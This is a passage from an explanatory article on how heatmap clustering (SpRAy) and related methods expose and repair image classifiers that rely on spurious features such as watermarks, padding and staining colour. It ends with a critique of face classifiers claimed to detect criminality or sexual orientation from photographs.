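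They tested this by filling the strips in other ways. On pictures of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, a random plain colour less, and plain sky blue least. Two other alternatives were mirroring the picture at its edges and cropping it to a square, though cropping also enlarges the aeroplane and so changes more than the border. On pictures without aeroplanes, a suitable plain colour raised the score, and strips at the top and bottom raised it more than strips at the sides.

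These tests also improved the feature's name. Lapuschkin and colleagues settled on uniform, sky-like areas at the top and bottom of the picture, which is more accurate than "padding" because a sky-blue strip works nearly as well as repeated pixels. They warn that the network might report aeroplanes whenever someone points a camera at an empty sky. But the strips are only part of what the network uses, since most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures falls on the aeroplane.

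### What the computer did and what people did

The paper says that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies for horses "without any human interaction", but its abstract describes the method more accurately as "semi-automated". The program computed the heatmaps, linked them and sorted them into groups without being told to look for text or borders. This separation was automatic apart from settings such as the size of the grid.

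People named the features by looking at the program's output. For the second group, this was a set of pictures and heatmaps in which someone had to recognise a source tag. Someone also had to notice that the second and fourth groups have the same feature. They are probably separate only because the tag lands in a different part of the grid when the program forces upright and wide pictures into the same square shape. The program also had no way to determine that a tag is a confounder and a rider perhaps less of one, since both occur with the label and both receive relevance.

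People also decided where to look, by comparing the eigenvalues of different classes, and they designed and ran the tests. The eigenvalues gave little sign that the Fisher vector classifier relies on plain backgrounds in the upper part of aeroplane pictures, but Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this on the t-SNE map.

The automatic part reduced a large pile of heatmaps to a few groups that a person could look through. The padding shows that this can matter, because a strip along the edge is harder to dismiss when it appears in a whole group of heatmaps than in just one. But this is a single discovery by the people who built the tool, so it doesn't show how many confounders the method would miss.

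### Why a fixed place matters

SpRAy compares heatmaps square by square. If two simplified heatmaps each have a relevance of 1 in one square and 0 everywhere else, the distance between them is 0 when the square is the same and √2 when it isn't, whether the two squares are side by side or in opposite corners. A tag that is always in the lower left therefore produces very similar heatmaps, even when the photographs have nothing else in common. The same applies to the padding, which is always at the edge, and to the water in boat pictures, which is nearly always at the bottom.

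An umbrella can be anywhere in a photograph, so if a classifier relied on umbrellas, heatmaps marking one on the left would be no closer to heatmaps marking one on the right than to heatmaps marking something else entirely. Clustering can also group different features together, since heatmaps marking a dog and a suitcase in the same part of the picture would look alike. Finding only one group is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is sound. The neural network's horse heatmaps formed one group, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had other evidence that it was using the horses, but a network that relied on rain might also produce a single group.

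Medical scans suit the method better than street scenes, as long as the same part of the body appears in the same place in every scan. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to heatmaps of brain scans and computed an average heatmap for each group. Averaging would blur a feature whose position varied between scans.

### A thousand classes and deeper layers

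People can compare eigenvalues by eye for 20 classes, but not for the 1,000 in the standard version of ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) replaced this step with a score in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. For each class, their program divides the heatmaps into clusters several times, using a different number of clusters each time, and measures how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside them. The average of these measurements, τ, is high when some heatmaps are well separated from the rest, so people can inspect the classes with the highest τ first. Anders and colleagues also drew their maps from the eigenvectors instead of the original links, using UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which has the same purpose as t-SNE.

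With VGG-16, a common image network, this led them to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and shop mannequins wearing stoles. The class "laptop" scored strikingly high because of many nearly identical computer-rendered pictures of a laptop lid, all from the same angle.

To check the ranking, they looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged whether each contained a likely confounder. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of one. In the other two sets, the score was hardly better than chance at predicting one, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a likely confounder. The ranking can therefore help to decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't show that a class is free of confounders. The check also depended on the judgement of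 the people who did it, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge.

Their other extension handles features that have no fixed position in the image. LRP works backward through every layer to reach the pixels, so it can stop early and assign relevance to the numbers inside the network. In a deeper layer, different numbers respond to different patterns, and the response depends less on exactly where the pattern is. Two features in the same region of the picture can therefore have separate relevance in that layer.

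Anders and colleagues compared layers for three classes. The heatmaps for "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the pixel level, where the groups contained the identical laptop lids and a grey border with a watermark. Those for "swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer in the paper's numbering. In one group there, the relevance was on men's bare upper bodies, a concept-level feature that varies in pose and position and often appears next to the trunks.

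This group was only the third most distinct of 32. The first two contained good pictures of swimming trunks and no visible confounder. A program that flagged the most distinct group as the problem would have been wrong, and Anders and colleagues conclude that a person still has to make the final decision.

### When a group is not what it seems

A distinct group of heatmaps may also reflect a feature that barely affects the output. Anders and colleagues pasted several of the marks they had found into every picture of a test set with 100 classes. The cutting pattern from the jigsaw puzzles made accuracy fall sharply. The watermark from the garbage trucks made little difference, which surprised them because the heatmaps had highlighted it clearly.

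A mannequin's head is harder to paste because it looks different in each photograph, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to find the direction in a layer that distinguishes stole pictures with such a head from those without. They then moved the embeddings of other pictures in that direction. At layer 4, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the largest score for a picture, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. But a heatmap for the direction marked the stole as well as the head, and adding "stole" to a picture would be expected to raise the score for "stole". At layer 10, where the direction corresponded almost entirely to the head, the scores still shifted towards "stole", but not enough to overtake the correct class. The network probably does rely on mannequin heads, though less than one would infer from the layer 4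 scores.

Another group of stole pictures had rounded corners, but all of them also showed the same person in the same blue stole. The name people had given, "rounded corners", therefore covered two features, which neither the group nor the direction could separate. When Anders and colleagues suppressed the direction at an early layer, the corners lost relevance. When they suppressed it at a later layer, mainly the blue stole did.

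SpRAy can miss even a simple colour confounder. In a test with handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, colouring a fifth of the examples of a single digit for each. They kept the relevance of the red, green and blue values separate so that the heatmaps would preserve the colour. SpRAy separated the coloured digits from the white ones in most of the networks that had learned the colour. It did not reveal the problem for the digit 8, although that network had a fairly strong tendency to label other coloured digits "8". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that SpRAy struggles more generally with harder confounders and with very few pictures that break the pattern.

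## A 2026 retest, from background brightness to gender

In most earlier work with SpRAy, which groups a classifier's heatmaps, the confounders were already in the photographs, and nobody had a complete list of the pictures that contained them. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a test using five confounders, from the brightness of a background to a person's gender. They knew the value of each confounder for every picture and checked how well SpRAy's groups matched it. They ran the test because most methods for repairing a biased classifier require knowing which pictures contain the confounder, and labelling thousands of pictures by hand is slow.

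### Five confounders

The simplest set, Squares, consists of computer-drawn pictures of a small red square on a plain background. The label marks whether the square is bright or dark, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.

Two sets use CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. In one, the label marks whether the person is smiling, and the confounder is the opacity of a watermark the researchers added to the lower right corner of every picture. In the other, the label marks whether the person has blond hair, and the confounder is gender.

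The last two sets are medical. Camelyon17 contains microscope pictures of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. The pictures come from two hospitals, one with pinker pictures and the other with more purple ones. Follicles contains pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a confounder.

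Each set has two classes and two values of the confounder, which makes four groups. Delzer and Bender built two versions of each set, with 1,000 pictures per version, except for Follicles, which was too small to resample. In the symmetric version, 490 of the 500 pictures in one class have one value of the confounder and 490 of the 500 in the other class have the other value, which leaves two groups of 10. In the asymmetric version, one class splits into 250 and 250, and the other into 490 and 10. They used 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation (checking the model during development), so a group of 10 provides eight pictures for training and two for validation. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of the nine sets.

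### Accuracy by group

A classifier that used only the confounder would be right on 980 of the 1,000 pictures in a symmetric set. To expose this, Delzer and Bender measured accuracy separately in each of the four groups, using new test pictures. If the four results are *a*₁ to *a*₄, then

average-group accuracy = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄.

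The classifier that used only the confounder would score 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, so its average-group accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy 0%. The actual classifiers had these scores before any repair:

| Confounder | Average group, symmetric | Worst group, symmetric | Average group, asymmetric | Worst group, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 51.1% | 1.8% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
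| Watermark opacity | 51.3% | 7.3% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Staining colour | 55.3% | 9.2% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Gender | 72.7% | 38.2% | 76.2% | 40.6% |

The follicle classifier scored 72.5% and 48.1%. Group accuracy is only indirect evidence of what a classifier relies on, but the first row leaves little doubt that the symmetric Squares classifier used almost only the background. The gender classifiers seem to have relied much less on their confounder.

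### How well the groups matched

Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on one class at a time and gave every picture in a cluster the same confounder label. The table shows how many pictures ended up in each group and what percentage of them belonged there. Each class, A and B, has two columns, one for each confounder value.

| Confounder and version | True group sizes | Class A, first value | Class A, second value | Class B, first value | Class B, second value |
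|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, symmetric | 490, 10, 10, 490 | 100% of 490 | 100% of 10 | 81.8% of 11 | 99.8% of 489 |
| Brightness, asymmetric | 250, 250, 490, 10 | 99.2% of 248 | 98.4% of 252 | 99.8% of 491 | 100% of 9 |
| Watermark, symmetric | 490, 10, 10, 490 | 99.1% of 470 | 20.0% of 30 | 58.3% of 12 | 99.4% of 488 |
| Watermark, asymmetric | 250, 250, 490, 10 | none | none | none | none |
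| Staining, symmetric | 490, 10, 10, 490 | none | none | 72.7% of 11 | 99.6% of 489 |
| Staining, asymmetric | 250, 250, 490, 10 | 71.3% of 195 | 64.5% of 299 | 99.8% of 489 | 81.8% of 11 |
| Follicle size | 401, 125, 114, 660 | 87.3% of 434 | 76.1% of 92 | 63.4% of 145 | 96.5% of 629 |
| Gender, symmetric | 490, 10, 10, 490 | none | none | none | none |
| Gender, asymmetric | 250, 250, 490, 10 | none | none | none | none |

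"None" means Delzer and Bender could not get labels good enough to use. The follicle figures are less certain than the rest because the group sizes in this table add up to 1,300 pictures, while the study's description of the set gives a total of 1,507 and a different breakdown.

The high percentages for the large groups mean little, since giving all 500 pictures in a class the more common value would already be right for 98% of them. The small groups are more informative. In the worst one, only 6 of the 30 pictures SpRAy put together belonged there. These groupings are very poor labels for a repair method, but they are more useful than they seem to someone looking for an unknown confounder, because the group contains 6 of the 10 such pictures in the class, at ten times the rate of the class as a whole.

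### Drawing the clusters by hand

Delzer and Bender drew the clusters behind these figures by hand, outlining them on a map of the heatmaps. This worked much better than the four standard clustering programs they tried first, of which only DBSCAN produced usable groups, and only occasionally.

They used ViRelAy, a web application that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) describe in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*. It shows such a map, with a point for each picture. When the user selects points, it displays the pictures, their heatmaps, or the heatmaps over grey versions of the pictures. Anders and colleagues recommend looking for small clusters away from the rest, because a strategy that the classifier uses for only a few pictures may depend on something peculiar to them.

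Delzer and Bender suspect that the clustering programs failed because the groups differed so much in size. This can happen with k-means, one of the four programs, which looks for the division that minimizes the sum of squared distances between points and the centre of their cluster. Suppose 490 points lie evenly between 0 and 1 on a line and 10 more lie at 2. Making the 10 points a separate cluster gives a sum of about 41. Cutting the 490 points in half and adding the 10 to the nearer half gives about 25, so k-means favours the second division, even though a person looking at the line would easily see the gap between the two groups.

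Outlining by eye is also a problem here because the people doing it knew what they were looking for. Delzer and Bender tried heatmaps from different layers of the network, different numbers of eigenvectors and two ways of drawing the map, until the groups matched the confounder or they gave up. Brightness separated best in a middle layer, and most of the other confounders did so near the end of the network. One of the map-drawing methods, UMAP, tended to split the large group, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect. The quality of the heatmaps didn't reliably predict the quality of the clusters, since clear heatmaps of faces often led to useless clusters while poor ones of squares worked well. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounder could repeat their results, so the percentages in the table are closer to a best case than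 to what a newcomer would get.

### Black bars and background colours

SpRAy sometimes grouped the pictures by a feature that nobody had planned. Some Camelyon17 pictures from one hospital have a black bar across part of the image. In the symmetric set, all of these happened to show healthy tissue, and they stood out so strongly that the staining colour did not form a separate group. In the gender sets, the maps often arranged the faces by background colour.

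Delzer and Bender count these results as failures, which is fair if the goal is to label a known confounder. For someone trying to discover unknown confounders, the black bar is the sort of thing the method should find. They did not test whether the classifier relied on the bar, partly because they had no labels for it or for the background colour.

### Why gender gave no labels

Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy is reliable only when the confounder is simple and clearly separable in the heatmaps. The order of the results, from brightness to gender, fits this conclusion, but the sets also differed in ways other than complexity.

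Small groups are probably part of the explanation. Ten dark backgrounds look much alike, whereas the heatmaps for ten blond men may have little in common. But small groups don't seem to be the whole problem, because SpRAy also did poorly on the evenly split classes in the asymmetric sets. For staining colour, it labelled about two thirds of the pictures correctly in the evenly split class, where guessing would give half. In the other class, it put 11 pictures in the small group, and 9 of them belonged there. For gender, it produced no usable labels even with 250 pictures in each group.

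Delzer and Bender also point out that the watermark was in every picture and varied continuously in opacity, whereas the source tag was on only some of the horse photographs. This difference may matter a great deal for a watermark, because if it is always in the same corner, the heatmaps will mark that corner in every picture and differ only in the strength and sign of the relevance. But continuity can't explain the overall order, since background brightness is also continuous and the gender labels have only two values.

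Another possible explanation is that the gender classifiers used their confounder less than most of the others did, which may well have made the clusters of heatmaps fainter. But the follicle classifier had an even higher worst-group accuracy and still gave fairly good labels, while the asymmetric watermark classifier got only 1% right in its worst group and gave none.

Gender may also have been the wrong label to check against. People recognise gender in a photograph from a combination of cues such as beards, hairstyles and makeup, and a classifier may use only some of them. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) generated altered faces that changed the output of a blond-hair classifier. In the examples they show, the faces generated for the original classifier gain or lose makeup, and the hair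 changes colour only in those generated after the classifier was repaired. If the classifier relied on makeup, a perfect clustering would separate faces with makeup from faces without it, and would only partly match the gender labels.

A better experiment would keep the classifier fixed. Researchers could train it once on a biased set, then run SpRAy on separate collections of pictures with 10, 50 or 250 from the rare group. The classifier would rely on the confounder equally each time, so any improvement would come from the size of the group. To isolate complexity, they could train two blond-hair classifiers, one with gender as the confounder and one with a watermark that is either present or absent, and weaken the watermark's correlation with the label until both classifiers had the same average-group accuracy. A third classifier, with a watermark of varying opacity, would test continuity.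 If gender still gave worse labels with equal reliance and equal group sizes, complexity would be the likely reason. The person outlining the clusters should not know the confounder, and the researchers should compare the clusters with CelebA's labels for both makeup and gender.

### What poor labels cost

Delzer and Bender used the labels in four repair methods:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
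- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) gives more weight to the groups on which the classifier is doing worst.
- P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) finds the direction in one of the network's layers that corresponds to the confounder, and removes differences along it.
- RR-ClArC (right-reason class artifact compensation) uses the same kind of direction, but retrains the classifier with a penalty for reacting to it.

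They ran each method twice, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. The table lists average-group accuracy with true labels first. The last column shows Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which doesn't use group labels.

| Picture set | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
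| Brightness, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Staining, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Across the 20 pairs of results, the methods improved average-group accuracy by 10.6 percentage points with true labels and 7.8 with SpRAy's. This difference understates the disadvantage of using SpRAy's labels, because the table leaves out the four sets for which SpRAy gave no labels or labels for only one class. On those sets, someone would have to label the pictures by hand before using any of the four methods.

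Wrong labels explain only some of the differences. SpRAy's labels for brightness were nearly perfect, yet P-ClArC did 9 points worse with them on one version of Squares and RR-ClArC did 7 points better on the other. Much of this is probably luck in choosing the final model. Delzer and Bender tried many settings for these two methods and kept the model with the best average-group accuracy on the validation pictures. With two pictures in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

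Mislabelled validation pictures make this choice worse. On the watermark set, RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% with true labels to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. Another of its 20 leading candidates would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but selection by validation score missed it. On the follicles, the chosen model did worse than the classifier before repair.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

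CFKD, which did best overall, repairs a classifier by adding new pictures to its training set. Delzer and Bender first trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the same biased pictures as the classifier. They then used this generator to make four counterfactual images from each picture, changing the original only as much as needed to switch the classifier's output to the other class.

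A teacher looks at each result and decides whether it belongs to the new class. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives an example with follicles. If the program turns a growing follicle into a primordial one by removing cells, the picture is a true counterfactual. If it turns a primordial follicle into a "growing" one just by enlarging it, the picture is a false counterfactual, because only the confounder, size, has changed.

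The procedure discards true counterfactuals and adds false ones to the training set with their original label. Suppose the classifier labels a woman "blond", and the program gets it to output "not blond" by making her look like a man without changing her hair. The teacher decides that the person is still blond, so the training set gains a picture of a blond man, a group that is rare in it. Retraining on many such pictures weakens the correlation between gender and hair colour. The method can work even when the training set has no pictures of the rare group, since it creates them.

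Without group labels, Delzer and Bender couldn't use average-group accuracy to decide when to stop retraining. They instead used feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. It rises as the classifier comes to agree with the teacher about what separates the classes.

CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine sets and the second highest on two. It was the only method that made much difference to the gender classifiers, raising their accuracy from 72.7% to 79.1% and from 76.2% to 87.2%. The best of the other methods reached 74.5% and 78.6%, even with true group labels. On the asymmetric staining set, worst-group accuracy fell with CFKD from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't tell from the altered tissue pictures what had gone wrong, and they note that such pictures are difficult to judge without expert knowledge of tissue.

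### Who the teacher was

The teacher in this study was another classifier, though in practice it would be a human expert. Delzer and Bender trained the classifier on a version of the data in which all four groups were the same size, so it had not learned the confounder. Balancing the groups normally requires knowing the confounder and its value for each picture, so the teacher's training relied on group labels even though CFKD itself used none.

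With a classifier as the teacher, nobody has to name the confounder either. The teacher only checks whether the class has changed, so the method can reduce reliance on gender without anyone learning that gender was the problem. A person who saw image after image of a blond woman changed into a blond man would probably notice that gender was involved.

There is some evidence that people can act as the teacher. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher on a version of Squares with a weaker correlation than in the main experiments. The human's judgements improved the classifier, though less than the model's did. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the improvement came from the judgements and not just from the extra pictures.

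Bender helped develop CFKD, so people with a stake in one of the methods ran this comparison. The 2025 and 2026 papers are also not separate confirmations. Their CFKD scores for the follicles and the four symmetric sets are identical to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs.

### A follow-up with human judgements

No independent group appears to have repeated the study. The closest thing to a later test is *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) published in October. It reuses Squares, the blond-hair task and Camelyon17 to test a faster way of making counterfactuals, but it doesn't rerun SpRAy.

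The new method changes a picture's embedding along a fixed direction and turns the result back into a picture. Because a direction is supposed to change the same feature in every picture, a person can judge all the changes at once after looking at a few examples. On Squares, this worked as well as having a model judge each picture. The repair removed 80.1% of the remaining average-group error with one human decision per direction, and 79.2% with the model. On the blond-hair task, it removed 20.9% with the human decisions and 32.7% with the model. Bender and colleagues explain that the directions for faces were less cleanly separated, so one decision accepted or rejected a mixed batch of changes. They had also fitted these directions to CelebA's own labels, so the method did not have to discover gender.

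In another experiment, they had the program search for a confounder that nobody had planted. They used a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs, and an existing list of 6,144 directions. The program ranked the directions by how many pictures changed class when it edited them. One direction near the top had the automatic name "tracks". From the edited pictures, Bender and colleagues saw that it stood for a view down the middle of a receding track, rather than for rails in general. The first author judged this to be a confounder, and a round of CFKD raised average-group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The improvement is small because the classifier made few mistakes to begin with. Many of the edits also changed the whole scene, so it isn't certain that the view of the track changed the output.

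## Face classifiers that may have read clothing and grooming

A classifier that seems to rely on gender may instead rely on make-up, and photographs of faces contain many features that are correlated in this way. This problem affected two well-known studies. In one, from 2016, a classifier separated identity photographs of men the police had identified as offenders or suspects from those of other men. In the other, from 2018, a classifier predicted sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. In both cases, the researchers attributed at least part of the result to the structure of the face. Critics found differences in dress, expression and grooming in the photographs that might explain the results instead.

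### Identity photographs from the police and the web

In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with a beard or visible scars. They labelled 730 of the photographs "criminal", of which 330 came from public notices about wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. The other 1,126, labelled "non-criminal", came from the web, where organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had posted most of them.

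Wu and Zhang cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, removed the background, aligned the faces and reduced them to 80 × 80 greyscale pixels. The best of their four classifiers, a neural network, correctly classified 89.5% of the photographs outside its training set. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been correct for 60.7%.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers had a program mark the most informative regions of the face, then took measurements there between landmarks, fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. In the "criminal" group, the upper lip was on average more curved, the inner corners of the eyes were slightly closer together, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the two corners of the mouth was narrower. Classifiers that received only the landmarks were still right on 79% to 84% of the photographs.

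However, the average faces of the two groups looked almost the same. To explain this, Wu and Zhang proposed that both groups vary around the same centre, but the "criminal" faces vary more. They clustered the faces within each group and averaged each cluster, which gave four typical faces for the "criminal" group and three for the other.

### Collars, smiles and cameras

In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov criticised the study as a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. Critics also pointed out that only some of the men in the published examples wore white-collared shirts, and that the typical "non-criminal" faces seemed to be smiling slightly.

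In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang replied that they had cut out the faces before training, so the classifiers never received the collars. This probably rules out the shirts as a cue, though a crop that includes the upper neck might contain the edge of a collar. But Wu and Zhang conceded that the collars suggested a difference in social and economic status, which they had no data to control for, and they expected controlling for it to lower the accuracy.

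Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues did not see any smiles, but did find the "non-criminal" faces somewhat more relaxed. Even a faint smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart, which widens the angle between them as measured from the nose. Wu and Zhang found a wider angle in the "non-criminal" faces, so a landmark measurement that looks like anatomy may partly reflect expression.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. All the "criminal" photographs came from the police and all the others from the web, so any difference between these sources matches the label perfectly. Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out one such difference, the faint traces that individual cameras leave in a picture, by adding random noise. The network's accuracy fell to 76.9%, still well above 60.7%, so camera traces are unlikely to explain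 the whole result. But noise does not remove differences in lighting or expression.

They had also assigned the labels at random and retrained the classifiers, whose accuracy then fell to 48%. This shows that the classifiers couldn't separate just any two groups of this size. But random labels don't match anything in the photographs, so the test can't show whether the original classifiers used facial structure, expression or the source of the picture. Government identity photographs for both groups would have been a better control.

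Bowyer and colleagues found the same flaw in a later study that reported 97% accuracy. Its "criminal" pictures were all scans of printed police photographs, while the rest were photographs of live people from five other collections. One of its authors told Bowyer and colleagues that the team had agreed to retract the study. Bowyer and colleagues also doubt that the label "criminal" could correspond to anything visible. They imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, after he commits it, in prison and after his release, and ask which a classifier should label "criminal".

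Wu and Zhang said they opposed any practical use of their method. They calculated that a man whom the classifier labelled "criminal" would have only a 4.4% chance of being one, because crime is rare. This assumes the classifier would be as accurate on the general population as on their photographs, which is doubtful if it relied on where the photographs came from.

### Photographs from a dating site

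In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs of white users from public profiles on a US dating site. They passed the photographs through VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to predict whether each person was gay or straight.

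The classifier saw one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person of the same gender, and its score is how often it correctly identified which person was gay. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier scored 81% for men and 71% for women, rising to 91% and 83% with five photographs of each person. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women on single photographs.

Wang and Kosinski then repeated the test with landmarks. Using only the outline of the face, the classifier scored 75% for men and 63% for women. Wang and Kosinski also made average faces from the photographs with the most extreme classifier scores. In these, the gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, while the lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels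 before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. They acknowledged that the classifier also used grooming. Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) reported that, after a public outcry, the journal that had accepted the paper re-examined it and carried out an ethical review.

### What an average face keeps

An average face is computed one pixel at a time, so a feature stays sharp if it is in the same place in every photograph and fades if its position varies. In an invented example, two groups of four people have identical jaws and wear white shirts. The photographer held the camera lower for group A, which makes the chin look larger and moves its edge down by one pixel. Everyone in group A also wears a small black pin, each at a different height, and nobody in group B wears one.

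The table gives the brightness of seven pixels in a vertical line from the chin down to the shirt, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Skin is 70 and the shadow under the chin is 20.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first person | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A, second person | 70 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A, third person | 70 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
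| A, fourth person | 70 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Average of A** | 70 | 70 | 20 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| **Average of B** (all four alike) | 70 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The pin separates the two groups perfectly, but averaging blurs it into the shirt, which looks light grey even though nobody wore a light grey shirt. With 20 possible heights and 20 people, the shirt would have a brightness of 95 and look almost white. The edge of the chin stays perfectly sharp. Someone comparing the two averages would conclude that people in group A have longer jaws, when the real differences are the pin and the height of the camera.

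Glasses are always in front of the eyes, so they remain visible when faces are averaged, but only faintly if few people wear them. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) found glasses on 20% of the gay women and 4% of the straight women in a later set of dating photographs. If the frames have a brightness of 0 and the skin has a brightness of 70, the average brightness where the frames sit is 56 for the gay women and 67 for the straight women. The fivefold difference in the share wearing glasses then looks like a slight shadow around the eyes.

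Baseball caps may have had a similar effect on Wang and Kosinski's average faces. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang say straight men and lesbians wore caps more often, and the caps left a shadow on the average forehead. They also report smaller foreheads for these two groups. A brim that covers part of the forehead in some photographs could make the average forehead look smaller, though they don't test this.

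The same arithmetic could also explain Wu and Zhang's nearly identical averages. If their classifiers used something about the source of the photographs that varied from picture to picture, averaging would have removed it, as it removed the pin.

### Seven questions about appearance

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, who had criticized the first study, also responded to the second in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian did not, that the average gay man had glasses, and that the average straight man had a darker beard and skin. They surveyed 8,000 Americans online, asking them their gender, their sexual orientation and 77 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they wore eyeshadow or had a beard.

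The answers matched what they had seen in the average faces. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them, which suggests the difference is due to style rather than eyesight. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. This difference disappeared among men in their forties, which fits changing fashions better than an effect of hormones before birth. Men attracted to women were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, a simpler explanation for their darker skin than the hormonal one Wang and Kosinski had suggested.

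Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested how well such answers predict orientation, using the same kind of pairs as Wang and Kosinski. For pairs of women, answers about eyeshadow alone scored 63%. Adding answers to six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised the score to 70%, almost the same as the photograph classifier's 71%. Height, which has more to do with biology, scored only 51%, although very tall women were more common among the lesbians.

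The survey shows that grooming and lifestyle could account for the result for women. It doesn't show that the classifier used them, because the respondents were not the people in the photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also don't give a comparable score for men, for whom the classifier did better.

They attribute the differences in face shape to camera angle, suggesting that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and that straight women tend to do so from above. The nostrils are more visible in the average straight man and the average lesbian, which fits this explanation. Camera angle would affect landmarks as well as pixels, so a classifier given only the outline of a face may not be using anatomy.

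### The replies

Kosinski and Wang answer that VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, so it should mostly ignore things that change, such as expression. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, who trained classifiers on the output of the same network. One distinguished happy from neutral expressions with 92% accuracy, and another picked out every face turned to the right among 576 test images. The network's output therefore contains information about expression and pose.

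Kosinski and Wang also cite heatmaps that mark the face and not the background. These are evidence that the classifier didn't mainly use the background, but they can't separate anatomy from grooming, because make-up, glasses and beards are on the face. The classifier did about as well on Facebook photographs, which makes it unlikely that the signal was specific to dating sites, although people choose their own Facebook pictures too.

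Finally, they argue that the privacy risk remains even if the differences come entirely from grooming, since people make many grooming choices unconsciously. That is a reasonable point about privacy, but it does not help establish which features the classifier relied on.

### Faces reduced to 25 coloured squares

In a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from dating sites. He rebuilt Wang and Kosinski's two kinds of classifier and added a third, which received each face blurred to 5 × 5 pixels. An image that small shows only a coarse pattern of colour and brightness, without recognisable eyes, nose or mouth. The table gives the scores on pairs.

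| Input | Men, one photograph | Men, three | Women, one photograph | Women, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
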